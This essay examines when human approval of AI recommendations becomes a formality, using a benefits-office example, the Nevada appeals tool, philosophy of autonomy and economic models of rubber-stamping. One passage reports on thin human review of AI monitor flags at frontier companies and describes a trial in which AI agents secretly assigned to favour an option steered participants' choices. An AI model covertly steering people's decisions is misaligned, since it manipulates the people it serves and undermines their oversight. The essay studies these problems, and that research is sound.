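# Human agency and meaningful choice under AI assistance: when human decisions become purely formal

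## What it means for a human decision to become a formality

A human decision becomes a formality when a procedure still requires someone's approval but the approval no longer affects the outcome. Artificial intelligence now informs many human decisions. In welfare offices and hospitals, software recommends what to do about an applicant or a patient, and a staff member approves the recommendation. In private life, people ask AI assistants which job to take or whether to sign a lease. The person keeps the right to decide in all of these cases, but may not actually be making the decision.

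An AI system processes an application for unemployment benefit and recommends refusal, and a benefits officer clicks "approve" under the recommendation. The file records a human decision whether she read the application, checked a doubt about the work history and concluded that the recommendation was right, or just clicked because she had forty cases to clear before lunch. What would have to be true for her to have decided anything?

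The example closely resembles a real case. In early 2026, Nevada's employment agency was preparing to use a Google-run tool for appeals over unemployment benefits. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the tool reads the material from an appeal hearing, checks the relevant state law and drafts a ruling, which a referee (the state employee who handles the appeal) must sign. Officials say drafting takes about five minutes with the tool, compared with ten minutes to several hours for a referee working without AI. Human review adds ten to thirty minutes. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, calls the system a tool and insists that a human review everything it produces.

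Google's contract required a success rate of 90 percent, measured by whether state workers judged the rulings correct, and the state hoped for somewhat better. At exactly that rate, a referee who signed every draft unread would issue one wrong ruling in ten. The review is meant to protect the claimants in those cases. Whether it does depends on how the referee uses those ten to thirty minutes, which no one can tell from the signature.

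### Being in the loop and deciding

*Decision support* is software that scores, ranks, recommends or drafts, and leaves the last step to a person. The *reviewer*, here the officer, takes that step by approving, changing or rejecting what the system recommends. The *decision subject*, here the applicant, is the person the decision is about. *Rubber-stamping* means approving recommendations without assessing them.

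*Formal agency* is the recognised right or role of deciding, regardless of what actually settles the outcome. The officer has it on both mornings because it comes with her job. *Substantive agency* is actually deciding, which means having real alternatives, weighing the reasons oneself, and being able to change the outcome. Philosophers disagree about how much each of these conditions demands, but even this rough definition distinguishes the two mornings. Substantive agency doesn't require disagreeing with the system. An officer who agrees with it in every case this year may still have decided every one of them, provided she looked at the reasons and would have decided differently if they had supported a different outcome.

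A reviewer can lack substantive agency without being lazy. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, discusses police officers who search air passengers after an algorithm has flagged them using booking records and social media data. Officers can in theory ignore a tip, but Wagner thinks this is very unlikely, partly because the police use each search to test whether the algorithm is targeting the right people, and skipped searches would spoil the test. He also cites an estimate by the EU's border agency that a border guard has on average twelve seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Wagner uses the term "quasi-automation" for such arrangements, in which a person is present but the process runs much as it would without one.

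A person who must act on a system's output before it takes effect is usually called a *human in the loop*. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare this person to a gate, because the process can't produce a decision without them. They compare a human *on* the loop, who can stop or alter a process that otherwise runs by itself, to a switch. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human *over* the loop, who sets objectives and looks at overall performance instead of single cases. The same paper rates in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest of the three, and warns that it decays into rubber-stamping when there are many cases.

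Requiring a person's approval guarantees less than it seems to. If an officer approves whatever appears on her screen, the office needs her click for every decision, but her click has no influence on what it decides. The phrase "in the loop" describes her place in the process, not what she is thinking or what would happen if she said no.

*Human oversight* is a broader term for any arrangement in which people watch, correct or stop an AI system. Baum and Laux use it more strictly, for people who are prepared and positioned to step in and reduce risk. By their standard, someone who must click "approve" and does so without judgement is in the loop but isn't overseeing anything. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets a similar standard for research teams, focusing on authority. It treats approval as substantive only if the approver can inspect the evidence and objections, ask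 for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or escalate it.

### The stages of a decision

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work shared by people and machines into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. This model is the standard correction to "the AI recommends and the human decides", which treats a decision as a single event at the end. In the benefits office, the stages are as follows.

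| Stage | What it involves | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collecting pay records, the employer's statement and the applicant's letters | AI system |
| Analysing it | Working out what the records show and which rules apply | AI system |
| Choosing | Granting or refusing the benefit | AI system recommends, officer approves |
| Acting | Sending the letter, starting or stopping payment | Payment software |

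The 2000 model divides the choosing stage into a ten-step scale. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. Baum and Laux point out that the scale treats this as one more increment, although the person's role has changed in kind, from approving the action to being able to stop it. If the officer goes home sick, no applicant gets an answer at level 5, but at level 6 every applicant gets the system's answer.

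The stages matter most when the officer seems to have kept the whole decision. Suppose the system only gathers and analyses information, without making a recommendation, and the choice is entirely hers. An applicant has missed two appointments at the job centre because he was in hospital, but the hospital's letter is in an attachment that the system failed to process. Her screen shows "two missed appointments, no reason given". The rules require refusal in such a case. She thinks it over carefully, under no pressure, and refuses.

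She still has full control of the third stage, since she could have granted the benefit and her decision would have stood. But almost any conscientious officer would have refused based on that summary, and the missing letter settled the case. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* makes the general point that an actor that controls which evidence and alternatives a person sees can influence the decision without having any right to approve it.

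The Nevada agency found faults of this kind when it tested the tool on old appeals. The tool sometimes failed to draw on all the documents, which is a fault in gathering, and sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law, which is a fault in analysis. Sewell told The Nevada Independent that both problems had been fixed. A referee who checks only whether the draft ruling follows from the facts and law it states could miss either fault, because the reasoning from those premises might be sound.

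A person can decide without doing all four stages. Officials relied on clerks to prepare their files long before software, and people rarely concluded that the clerks were running the office. An officer still seems to be deciding if she can check the material behind the summary when she has reason to. Baum and Laux offer a useful test, which is whether the person could, in principle, have formed the same judgement by independent means. A judge who sees a risk score but also hears the case could have, while a surgeon who sees the edges of a tumour through an augmented-reality overlay could not, because the overlay is part of how the surgeon sees. They treat this as a matter of degree. An officer who can open the original documents, and sometimes does, is close to the judge's position, while one who only ever sees summaries is considerably nearer the surgeon's. Nevada's referees have an advantage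 here, at least where the referee who signs the ruling also heard the witnesses.

### Whose agency is at stake

The discussion so far has focused on the officer, as does most of the research. Ji (2026) criticises this focus in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*. Work on human oversight asks whether the judge, physician or caseworker still exercises sound judgement, but Ji thinks the central question is whether the person affected by the decision has room to understand, question and reshape it.

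An official can really decide a case without giving the person affected any say in it, and the reverse can also happen. A scrupulous officer may weigh every document while the applicant never learns which fact counted against him. Or the officer may rubber-stamp the refusal, and the applicant may then get full reasons and a fresh hearing from someone else, which gives him a good deal of say even though the first officer had none. In Nevada, the tool can handle an appeal without the claimant's consent. State senator Dina Neal objected to that on behalf of the claimants, and more careful referees would not resolve her objection.

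The third person whose agency may be at stake is someone who uses an AI assistant to run their own affairs. They live with the results of their own decisions, and their formal agency is almost complete, since nobody can overrule an adult who picks one job over another. But the assistant may have drawn up the list of jobs and described what each would be like. Ji uses the phrase "the illusion of opting" for this sort of situation, in which someone faces what looks like a momentous choice while their capacity to make one weakens.

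One person can occupy two of these positions. The refused applicant asks an assistant whether an appeal is worth the trouble, and drops the idea when the assistant rates his chances as poor. He was first the decision subject and then the user, and a remedy aimed at the officer would not have helped him in the second role.

### Where the worry came from

The worry is older than modern AI. Wagner traces one line of it to 1951, when Paul Fitts published a list of which tasks machines do better and which people do better. Engineers then used the list to divide up the work. Aviation and industrial process control were the first fields to have long experience with the result. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation: the more the machine does, the less practice and awareness the operator has when it fails. The four-stage model grew out of the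 same field.

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 on autonomy in British weapons. By 2014 the phrase was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, and in 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the concept a theoretical basis. The phrase has since spread through AI ethics, although Liu and Xu acknowledge that it has no universally accepted definition.

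Data protection law addresses the problem by protecting the person being judged. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", which gives organisations a reason to put a person somewhere in the process. Wagner objects that even a rubber stamp may then take a decision outside the rules on full automation. In 2017, European regulators asked for human involvement that was more than "a token gesture". In a study for the Council of Europe, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) listed unemployment benefits among the decisions that public bodies could hand to AI. He argued that many risks of discrimination are much the same whether or not a person makes the final decision, since people may follow a computer blindly or use its advice to reduce their own responsibility.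 The EU institutions' privacy regulator, the EDPS (2025), likewise warns that merely adding a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, goes further, concluding that the right has failed at everything its defenders wanted from it, from accuracy to dignity, and that the law should look for other ways to foster human agency.

These traditions mostly dealt with a person facing one output at a time, such as an alarm or a score. AI agents have changed what there is to review, because they carry out tasks of many steps with little direction in between. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who must follow an agent's plans, its choice of tools and its intermediate results, all arriving faster than anyone can read them. The agent occasionally stops to ask for permission, and after enough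 requests people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which is known as "approval fatigue". Users must also oversee the same agent they are relying on to get their own work done. In a benefits office, such an agent could request the employer's records, assess them, draft the refusal and queue the letter, while the officer only clicked a confirmation box at each step.

Human decisions are closer to being a formality at the companies that build AI than at any welfare office. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week and that people review about 50 of them. People at these companies still make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model. But Pistillo and colleagues caution that even in these cases, a human's formal approval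 may not guarantee a human decision, because people who approve proposals tend to accept what those who prepared them suggest. They cite a trial in which, 86 percent of the time, participants chose the option that their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour. Some of those participants would presumably have chosen the same option unaided, so the figure does not measure how many decisions the agents made.

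## What a choice needs in order to be substantive

Suppose a system recommends to four benefits officers that they refuse an applicant who missed two appointments at the job centre. All four click "approve" to accept the recommendation.

Ana reads the whole file, looks for a good reason behind the missed appointments, finds none and agrees with the system. Ben has time to read the file and full power to reject the recommendation, but signs without opening it. Carla reads the file and thinks the recommendation is wrong, but overriding it takes an hour she doesn't have and requires the consent of a supervisor who never gives it. David carefully reads a case for refusal that the system wrote, which omits everything in the applicant's favour, and it convinces him.

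Nearly everyone would say that Ana decided the case and Ben didn't. Carla and David are harder to classify, and what went wrong for Carla clearly differs from what went wrong for David. Several philosophical accounts bear on the question, but they concern other subjects, such as poverty, the good life and moral blame, so all of them need some adapting to fit an office. They agree about Ana but differ about the others, and the differences help to distinguish the things a real choice requires.

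### Real options

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished between having a freedom on paper and being able to use it. *Development as Freedom* (Sen, 1999) describes development as the expansion of people's "real freedoms", which depend on things like schools and health care as well as on political and civil rights. Someone who never learned to read may have the legal right to become a lawyer but be unable to use it. Sen would judge how well off people are by their "capabilities", the substantive freedoms they have to lead a life they have reason to value. The rules of Carla's office allow officers to override the system, but whether she has that freedom in substance depends on the missing hour and the supervisor. Economists who study organisations make a related distinction between formal authority and real authority, which is effective control over a decision.

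In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked what makes someone a part-author of their own life. Penner's *Taking Raz Seriously* sets out his three conditions, which are the right mental abilities, an adequate range of significant options, and independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation by others. Raz also distinguished having the capacity for autonomy from succeeding in using it. Ben met all three conditions that afternoon but did not use that capacity.

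Raz illustrated the need for options with a man who has fallen into a pit and can't get out. The man still makes choices, such as whether to eat now or later, but none that could shape his life. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, stresses that the man may have fallen in by bad luck. In that case no one is coercing or deceiving him, and his mind may work well, but he still can't live on his own terms. Carla's situation is a mild version of this. Nobody threatened her, but the deadline and the procedure left her with only one thing to do.

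Adding options doesn't necessarily make a choice more substantive. Wall argues that the quality of the options matters as well as their number, including whether the person thinks any are worth taking and whether any actually are. An officer whose screen offers five grounds for refusing a benefit but no way to grant it has no choice about whether to grant it. Ji likewise thinks that the illusion of "opting", a term borrowed from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, can arise when there are many options.

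Wall also uses a distinction of Sen's to construct a subtler case, in which a person gets exactly what she would have chosen, and gets it because she would have chosen it, but never has any say. Ben's best defence might be that his situation resembles hers. If engineers had trained the system on ten years of his own decisions, so well that it recommended refusal only where he would have refused, the applicants would get the decisions he would have made, even though he didn't make them. Wall thinks the person in his example lacks control over her life even though it suits her, and Ben seems to lack control over his cases in the same way. Still, an applicant who faced a perfect copy of Ben's judgement would have little to complain about in the result, whatever he thought of the procedure.

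Raz's theory is about whole lives, and one approval hardly affects whether Carla is the author of hers. The theory applies more directly to the applicant, who may lose his flat or have to take the first job on offer. The three conditions apply to the officers only by analogy.

### Motives of one's own

Much of the philosophy of autonomy focuses more on a person's motives than on their circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes freedom, which concerns the ability to act, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires that move someone to act are independent and authentic.

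Harry Frankfurt's version, from 1971, starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a person's will as whichever desire produces action. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular desire to be one's will. An unwilling addict takes a drug because he craves it, but he wants the craving not to win. His will isn't free, because it isn't the will he wants to have. Frankfurt called someone with no second-order volitions a "wanton". *Frankfurt's Theory* quotes him as saying that a wanton's essential characteristic is "that he does not care about his will".

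Ben could be any of these people. He may hate his habit of signing without reading and give in to it anyway, he may never have thought about it, or he may have thought about it and be content because he trusts the system and likes going home early. In the last case he has the will he wants, so by Frankfurt's standard he signs freely. That is a reasonable thing to say about the signing, but it doesn't follow that he decided whether this applicant should get the benefit.

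David's case is harder for the theory to explain. He fully endorses his motive, which is to apply the rules correctly to the facts, and he would defend his conclusion to anyone. But the selection of facts had already determined that conclusion. Wall raises a similar objection to every account that considers only a person's psychology. Someone who meets the account's psychological standard could still be under the control of a manipulator who steers how he uses his abilities. He would pass the test, but he would no longer be leading his life on his own terms.

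Raz's independence condition is meant for such cases. Penner quotes him as saying that independence can't be reduced to the other conditions, and that it makes autonomy "in part a social ideal", a matter of proper relations between people. If a vendor tuned the system to win officers over, the vendor manipulated David. But the one-sidedness may be an accident of training, in which case nobody manipulated him, and it isn't clear that a condition about relations between people applies. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that Raz's account is deeply relational, perhaps more than other readers have appreciated, which makes the accidental version harder for the account to cover. In that version, David would be more like a man who fell into the pit without being pushed, though he wouldn't know he was in it.

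### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998) used the term "guidance control" for the kind of control over an action that makes a person morally responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) explain in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that guidance control requires the process that produces the action to be moderately responsive to reasons and to be the person's own.

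A process responds to reasons if, in a broad enough range of situations, it would lead the person to recognise strong reasons for or against acting, and to act accordingly. Phobias, potent drugs and coercive threats can all prevent this. An agoraphobic man may see that he should go outside to help someone, yet find it extremely hard to do it. Responsiveness is a property of the process actually at work, and the person doesn't have to be able to bring about the other situations. In the same way, a glass sitting on a shelf is fragile because it would break if it fell.

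One practical way to compare the officers is to change the file and see whether their decisions change. If the file included a hospital letter explaining both missed appointments, Ana would now grant the benefit. Ben would still refuse it because he never opens the file. Carla would notice the letter but approve the refusal anyway, much as the agoraphobic man stays indoors. David would respond to the letter only if the system's summary mentioned it.

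Ownership, the other half of guidance control, requires people to have "taken responsibility" for the way they decide. They must believe, on the basis of evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may have moral reactions to them as a result. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets this requirement and can't blame the coin afterwards. Ben is in much the same position, because he chose a way of deciding that doesn't take the applicant into account and has to answer for it.

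The ownership requirement excludes processes that a person has reason to disown, such as those produced by indoctrination, subliminal persuasion or strong nudging. David might have reason to disown his process once he learned how the system had chosen his facts. As with Raz's condition, this is easier to argue if somebody meant to mislead him.

### Meaningful human control

Fischer and Ravizza were mainly thinking about what happens in one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the theory to processes that involve both people and machines. Writing about autonomous weapons, they too denied that being "in the loop" is enough for control, partly because a person might be able to influence one part of a process but not the parts that matter most morally. They proposed two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

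The first, *tracking*, adapts the idea of responding to reasons. The system as a whole must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that those reasons concern. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought that a person knows something only if their belief follows the truth. They would believe it if it were true, and wouldn't if it were false. For the benefits system, let P be "the applicant had good cause to miss the appointments". Tracking the facts then requires that:

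- if P were true, the system would find good cause;
- if P were false, the system would not find good cause.

A system that can't process attachments fails the first requirement whenever the hospital's letter is in one, even if it is right about most applicants. A good track record can hide this failure. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, apparently without error, by checking for snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Tracking reasons is a further requirement, so if lawmakers decided that caring for a sick child counts as good cause, the system's recommendations would have to change as well.

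The second condition, *tracing*, adapts the idea of ownership. At least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold that person to account for those effects. Philosophers already used tracing to explain why a drunk driver is responsible for a crash despite being incapable at the time. The driver's responsibility goes back to the earlier choice to drink.

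An organisation can fail the tracing condition without anyone intending harm. In one of the paper's examples, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Something similar could easily happen in a benefits office. Developers might know that their tool skips some attachments but assume officers will look at them. The officers, who know they answer for refusals, might assume the tool has read everything.

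These conditions require less of the individual officer than one might expect. The relevant reasons could be those of the designers or legislators instead of hers, and nobody has to approve each case. Some writers on autonomous weapons insist that a person must decide on every attack shortly before it happens, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think people can exercise control from further away. They add that following the correct procedure isn't enough if the people in charge don't understand the machine.

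People can also have meaningful human control and use it for bad aims. In the paper's view, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has such control and is culpable for that reason. By the same logic, an agency director who deliberately tuned the system to refuse sick applicants could meet both conditions.

### Where the accounts disagree

The table applies each account to the four officers. It assumes that Carla wishes she could act on her own judgement.

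| Account | Ana studies the file and agrees | Ben signs unread | Carla disagrees but can't refuse | David believes a one-sided case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real opportunity | Has it | Has it and doesn't use it | Lacks it | Could refuse, but lacks the facts |
| Raz's three conditions | Meets them | Meets them, achieves nothing with them | Lacks options | Lacks independence if someone slanted the case |
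| Endorsement of one's motives | Yes | Yes, if he is content to sign unread | No | Yes |
| Guidance control | Yes | Not over this case, but he answers for not looking | No | Responds only to the summary; ownership doubtful |
| Meaningful human control | Likely | Possible, through other people | Possible, through other people | Not if the slant is an accident |

The accounts disagree most about Ben's case. He has a strong claim to have been free, since he had the time, the power and no regrets. But his freedom did not help the applicant, who needed someone to consider his case. Only guidance control explains what was wrong with Ben's decision, which is that nothing in the file could have changed it.

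Whether anyone intended the slant in David's summary matters, but the accounts treat intent in opposite ways. Deliberate slanting makes his position worse by Raz's standard, because someone has manipulated him. But it may leave the system under meaningful human control, because the system is responding to the reasons of whoever ordered the slant. If the slant is accidental, Raz's condition may not apply, and the tracking condition fails because the system has lost facts that everyone thinks are relevant. David would read the same summary in both cases and notice no difference.

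Carla didn't have a substantive choice under any of the accounts of individual choice. Meaningful human control is different because it describes a whole arrangement rather than one person's choice. An agency could achieve it with officers who decide nothing, if the system followed the law and the director understood its limits and took responsibility for them. Applicants might even do quite well under this arrangement. But the human decisions would then be the director's decisions about how the system works, and presenting an officer's signature as a decision on the case would be misleading.

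### Whether the power to refuse is necessary

A fifth officer, Eva, studies the file as thoroughly as Ana did, agrees with the recommendation and clicks "approve", and her click sends the refusal letter. She doesn't know that someone has disconnected the override button, so the system would have sent the same letter if she had pressed it. Did Eva decide?

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) attacked the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. According to Vihvelin, in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, all sides of the traditional debate about free will had assumed this principle. Frankfurt imagines that Black wants Jones to make a certain decision and can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is about to decide differently, Black will use threats,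 hypnosis or direct interference with his brain to make him decide and act as Black wishes. But Jones makes the decision Black wanted for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as if Black had never existed. Frankfurt adds that a machine could play Black's part.

One common reply, which *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* calls the "flicker of freedom" response, is that Black needs some earlier sign of what Jones will decide. Jones could have given a different sign, so he had some alternative. Philosophers dispute whether such a small alternative could matter to responsibility. Eva's case doesn't depend on the answer, because nothing would have interfered with her judgement, and she could have concluded that the applicant was right and pressed the button. If Jones is responsible for what he did, Eva is certainly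 responsible for approving the refusal. This assumes that her click sent the letter. If the letter was going out at midnight whatever she clicked, she formed a judgement but didn't decide anything.

Frankfurt proposed a replacement principle, under which people aren't responsible for what they did if they did it *only* because they couldn't have done otherwise. This excuses Carla, who approved for no other reason, but not a colleague with the same workload and supervisor who approved because she agreed with the system, though she was just as unable to refuse. Frankfurt discusses a similar pair of men, who each decide to do something and are then threatened with a severe penalty if they don't do it. One panics and acts out of fear alone, while the other acts on his original decision. Frankfurt admits that it may be very hard for anyone to know which motive a man acted on, and an office that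 looked only at the approvals of Carla and her colleague would have the same difficulty.

Carla's excuse also depends on what "couldn't" means. Frankfurt considers the objection that a threatened man can still defy the threat and take the punishment, and he invents the character Black partly to avoid it. Carla could perhaps have missed her deadline and gone over her supervisor's head. If she risked only an awkward meeting, she has much less of an excuse than if the software rejected every override.

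Frankfurt's argument is about responsibility, however, and an officer's power to refuse matters for other reasons too. Wall describes someone who weighs several options and picks the best, not knowing that it was the only one available. On finding out, this person would feel that the choice had lacked something significant. Wall agrees, because autonomy depends partly on what would have happened if the person had decided differently. Liu and Xu make a similar point about design, arguing that if a doctor disputes an AI diagnosis, the doctor's revision must take effect, and that a system which blocks it defeats the core of meaningful human control.

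Eva judged for herself and can fairly be asked to defend the refusal. But tomorrow she may find a hospital letter that the system missed in another applicant's file, and press the override button believing that this corrects the mistake. That applicant will still lose his benefit. Review protects applicants only when the reviewer disagrees with the system, and in those cases Eva cannot change the outcome.

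### Four conditions that can be tested

None of these accounts deals with all five officers satisfactorily, but together they suggest four working conditions for a substantive choice. The first three make the rough definition of substantive agency more precise, and the fourth adds to it. Researchers can test the conditions separately because a person can meet some and fail others.

Reviewers need *real options*. They must be able to approve, refuse or ask for more information without taking on an unreasonable burden, and Carla cannot. Written rules are weak evidence that reviewers have these options. Workload, permissions and what happens to people who say no are better evidence.

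They must also make their *own assessment*, so that a relevant change in the case would change their judgement. Ben does not meet this condition because he would have approved any file.

Their decision must have an *effect on the outcome*, meaning that a different decision would have led to a different result for the applicant. Eva's decisions don't meet this condition, and she could meet all the others for years without finding that out.

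The last condition is *ownership of the reasons*. Reviewers should be able to say why they decided as they did, know enough about where those reasons came from to answer for them, and still stand by them after learning what the system had omitted. This is looser than Fischer and Ravizza's requirement, and it has the advantage that David fails it if the missing facts would have changed his mind, whether or not anyone meant to mislead him.

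All four come in degrees. Fischer and Ravizza require only moderate responsiveness to reasons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone has to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. The threshold should presumably be higher for a refusal that could lead to a family losing its home than for a request for a replacement form.

Researchers can test the first three conditions fairly easily by varying the workload, altering the file or entering an override, and seeing what changes. Ownership is harder to observe, because David behaves just like Ana until someone shows him the missing letter.

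## Why a reasonable reviewer stops checking

Ben, the officer who approves recommendations without opening the file, may be neither lazy nor gullible. If the system is usually right, and reading one file takes time he could spend on another, he may reasonably conclude that most files aren't worth opening. Economists described this kind of rubber-stamping in companies long before modern AI existed, and in their explanation the person who signs makes no error of reasoning.

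### A boss who knows less than her adviser

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) try to explain why people with the right to decide often control so little. For example, shareholders have limited control over boards, and top executives often approve whatever their divisions propose. In the paper's model, a principal (the boss) can always overrule her agent (the adviser). She accepts his proposal when he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things, because she might choose something worse on her own. He then has real authority over the decision, although she still has the formal right to make it.

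The principal and the adviser face several possible projects, which look identical until someone investigates. At least one is bad enough that doing nothing is better than picking blindly. The principal has a probability E of learning what every project would bring, and E rises with her effort. Otherwise she learns nothing. The adviser has a probability e of learning the same. In the simplest version, the same project is best for both with probability a. Her favourite is worth B to her, and his is worth nothing to her if it differs from hers.

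If she finds out the facts, she picks her favourite and gets B. If only he finds out, he recommends his favourite and she accepts it, which brings her aB on average. If neither finds out, nothing happens. Writing g(E) for the cost of her effort, her expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eaB − g(E).

She should keep investigating until the burden of a little more effort equals its expected benefit, which happens when g′(E) = (1 − ea)B. Here ea is the chance that she will get a good recommendation without doing any work herself. The higher it is, the less her own investigation adds.

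Aghion and Tirole leave the cost function general. If the cost is BE²/2, so that each extra bit of certainty is harder to gain than the last, the condition becomes E = 1 − ea. The table compares a mediocre adviser (e = 0.5, a = 0.8) with a very good one (e = a = 0.95).

| | Mediocre adviser | Very good adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Principal finds out and decides | 60% | 9.8% |
| Adviser settles the case | 20% | 85.7% |
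| Neither knows, nothing happens | 20% | 4.5% |
| Adviser settles it in a way that is bad for her | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| Her payoff after the cost of effort | 0.58B | 0.91B |

Her formal authority is the same in both columns. With the better adviser, she loses most of her control but is much better off. That adviser's interests differ from hers in only 5 percent of cases instead of 20, but she catches so few of its bad recommendations that slightly more get past her.

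The stake B drops out of E = 1 − ea only because this example makes the cost of effort grow with the stake. If the cost didn't depend on the stake, doubling B would double E, from about 10 to about 20 percent with the very good adviser. So the theory predicts that a sensible officer will look harder at cases where more is at stake.

A benefits officer usually sees the recommendation before she decides whether to investigate, which weakens her incentive further. Aghion and Tirole also consider this order of events. Because she investigates only once there is a proposal, how often the adviser has one no longer affects her decision. With the same cost function, E = 1 − a, so she finds out for herself in 20 percent of cases with the mediocre adviser and 5 percent with the very good one.

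When software replaces the human adviser, the mismatch of interests becomes a mismatch between the recommendation and what the officer would have chosen if she had known the file. The officer also loses a benefit of not checking. In the 1997 model, an adviser works harder when the boss interferes less, because his ideas are more likely to go through, and this partly makes up for her loss of control. A benefits system doesn't read applications more carefully when the officer stops reading them.

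Even a principal who has learned nothing can benefit from her formal authority. Aghion and Tirole note that if she can verify what the adviser shows her, she can refuse to sign until he proves that his proposal isn't harmful. An officer could similarly decline to approve any refusal unless the applicant's own letters were attached.

### When a check stops paying

The officer's choice is simpler than the principal's. She has a recommendation in front of her and either opens the file or doesn't. Opening it pays if

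error rate × chance of catching an error × loss from the error > cost of checking.

Suppose a careful reading catches 60 percent of errors, a wrong decision causes a loss of 1,000 units, and each reading takes effort worth 10 units. Checking is then worthwhile only if the system's error rate is above 10 ÷ (0.6 × 1,000), or about 1.67 percent.

Now suppose the vendor improves the system, and its error rate falls from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. Before the update, the officer read every file and caught 60 percent of the errors, so 0.68 percent of all cases ended in an uncaught error. After the update, reading is no longer worth the effort and she stops, so the full 1.6 percent go uncaught. The improvement therefore raises the number of wrong decisions in 10,000 cases from 68 to 160. The error rate would have had to fall to 0.68 percent for the update to leave applicants no worse off.

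She may still be right to stop. If the same person bears the errors and does the checking, her average loss per case falls from 16.8 before the update (6.8 from errors and 10 from reading time) to 16 after it. Someone who uses AI to sort their own receipts is in roughly this position and may be right to stop checking.

The sudden drop in checking comes partly from assuming that all files are alike and that the officer knows the exact error rate. Officers with different workloads would stop at different points, so checking across an office would fade gradually. An officer might also know where the system tends to fail. Say that a tenth of files contain attachments, and that the system gets 10 percent of those wrong but only 0.67 percent of the rest. Its overall error rate is still 1.6 percent. An officer who knows only that rate will open no files, but one who knows about the attachments will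 open just the tenth that contain them, and uncaught errors will fall to 1 percent of cases.

### Losses that fall on someone else

In a benefits office, the officer does the checking, but the applicant bears most of the harm from errors. Suppose a wrong refusal costs the applicant 1,000, but the officer feels only 100 of that, through complaints, reprimands and her own conscience. Checking is then worthwhile to her only if the system gets more than 16.7 percent of cases wrong.

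Nevada's contract with Google would have allowed an error rate of 10 percent. At that rate, each check would save the applicant 60 on average, and the officer would give up 10 to do it, so checking would clearly be worthwhile overall. But the officer herself would gain only 6. If she follows her own incentives, she stops checking, and applicants lose an average of 100 per case instead of 40. Many officers care more about applicants than this assumes and would keep reading, but against their own interests.

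*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) rebuilds the 1997 model around this separation of interests. In this version, the principal is the employer and the agent is a human reviewer whose effort the employer wants. The AI learns the facts with some fixed probability and without effort. Since the reviewer gets a reasonable result even if the AI's choice goes through, a better AI gives her less reason to investigate, and she may "fall asleep at the wheel".

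In this model, formal authority makes a reviewer investigate more, because her findings can settle the matter when she has the final say. Suppose, using the paper's simplest cost function, that the AI's choice is worth 80 percent as much to her as her own favourite. If the AI finds the answer half the time, she finds it herself in 60 percent of cases when she has the final say and in 50 percent when the AI has it. If the AI finds the answer 95 percent of the time, those figures fall to 24 and 5 percent. So even a reviewer who keeps the final say investigates much less when the AI is better.

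The employer can end up worse off than with no AI. Suppose the reviewer has the final say and her favourite choice is worth 90 percent of the best possible result to the employer. Without AI, the employer gets that 90 percent. With an AI that finds the answer half the time, it gets 74 percent, and the AI has to succeed 90 percent of the time before the employer is back to 90. This result depends heavily on assuming that the reviewer would always find out the facts without AI. If she would find them out only half the time, any improvement in the AI helps the employer. AI therefore does the most damage to review in offices where people reviewed well before they had it.

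Athey and colleagues draw from this the odd conclusion that an employer might deliberately choose a less reliable AI than it could have, to keep its staff working. It might even choose an "antagonistic" AI, biased towards results its staff dislike, so that they work to stop the AI's recommendations going through. A benefits agency could hardly do either, since it would be knowingly giving bad advice about people's incomes. Athey's own summary is milder. She says organisations "need to change the way they motivate people" when AI does part of their jobs (quoted in Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2020).

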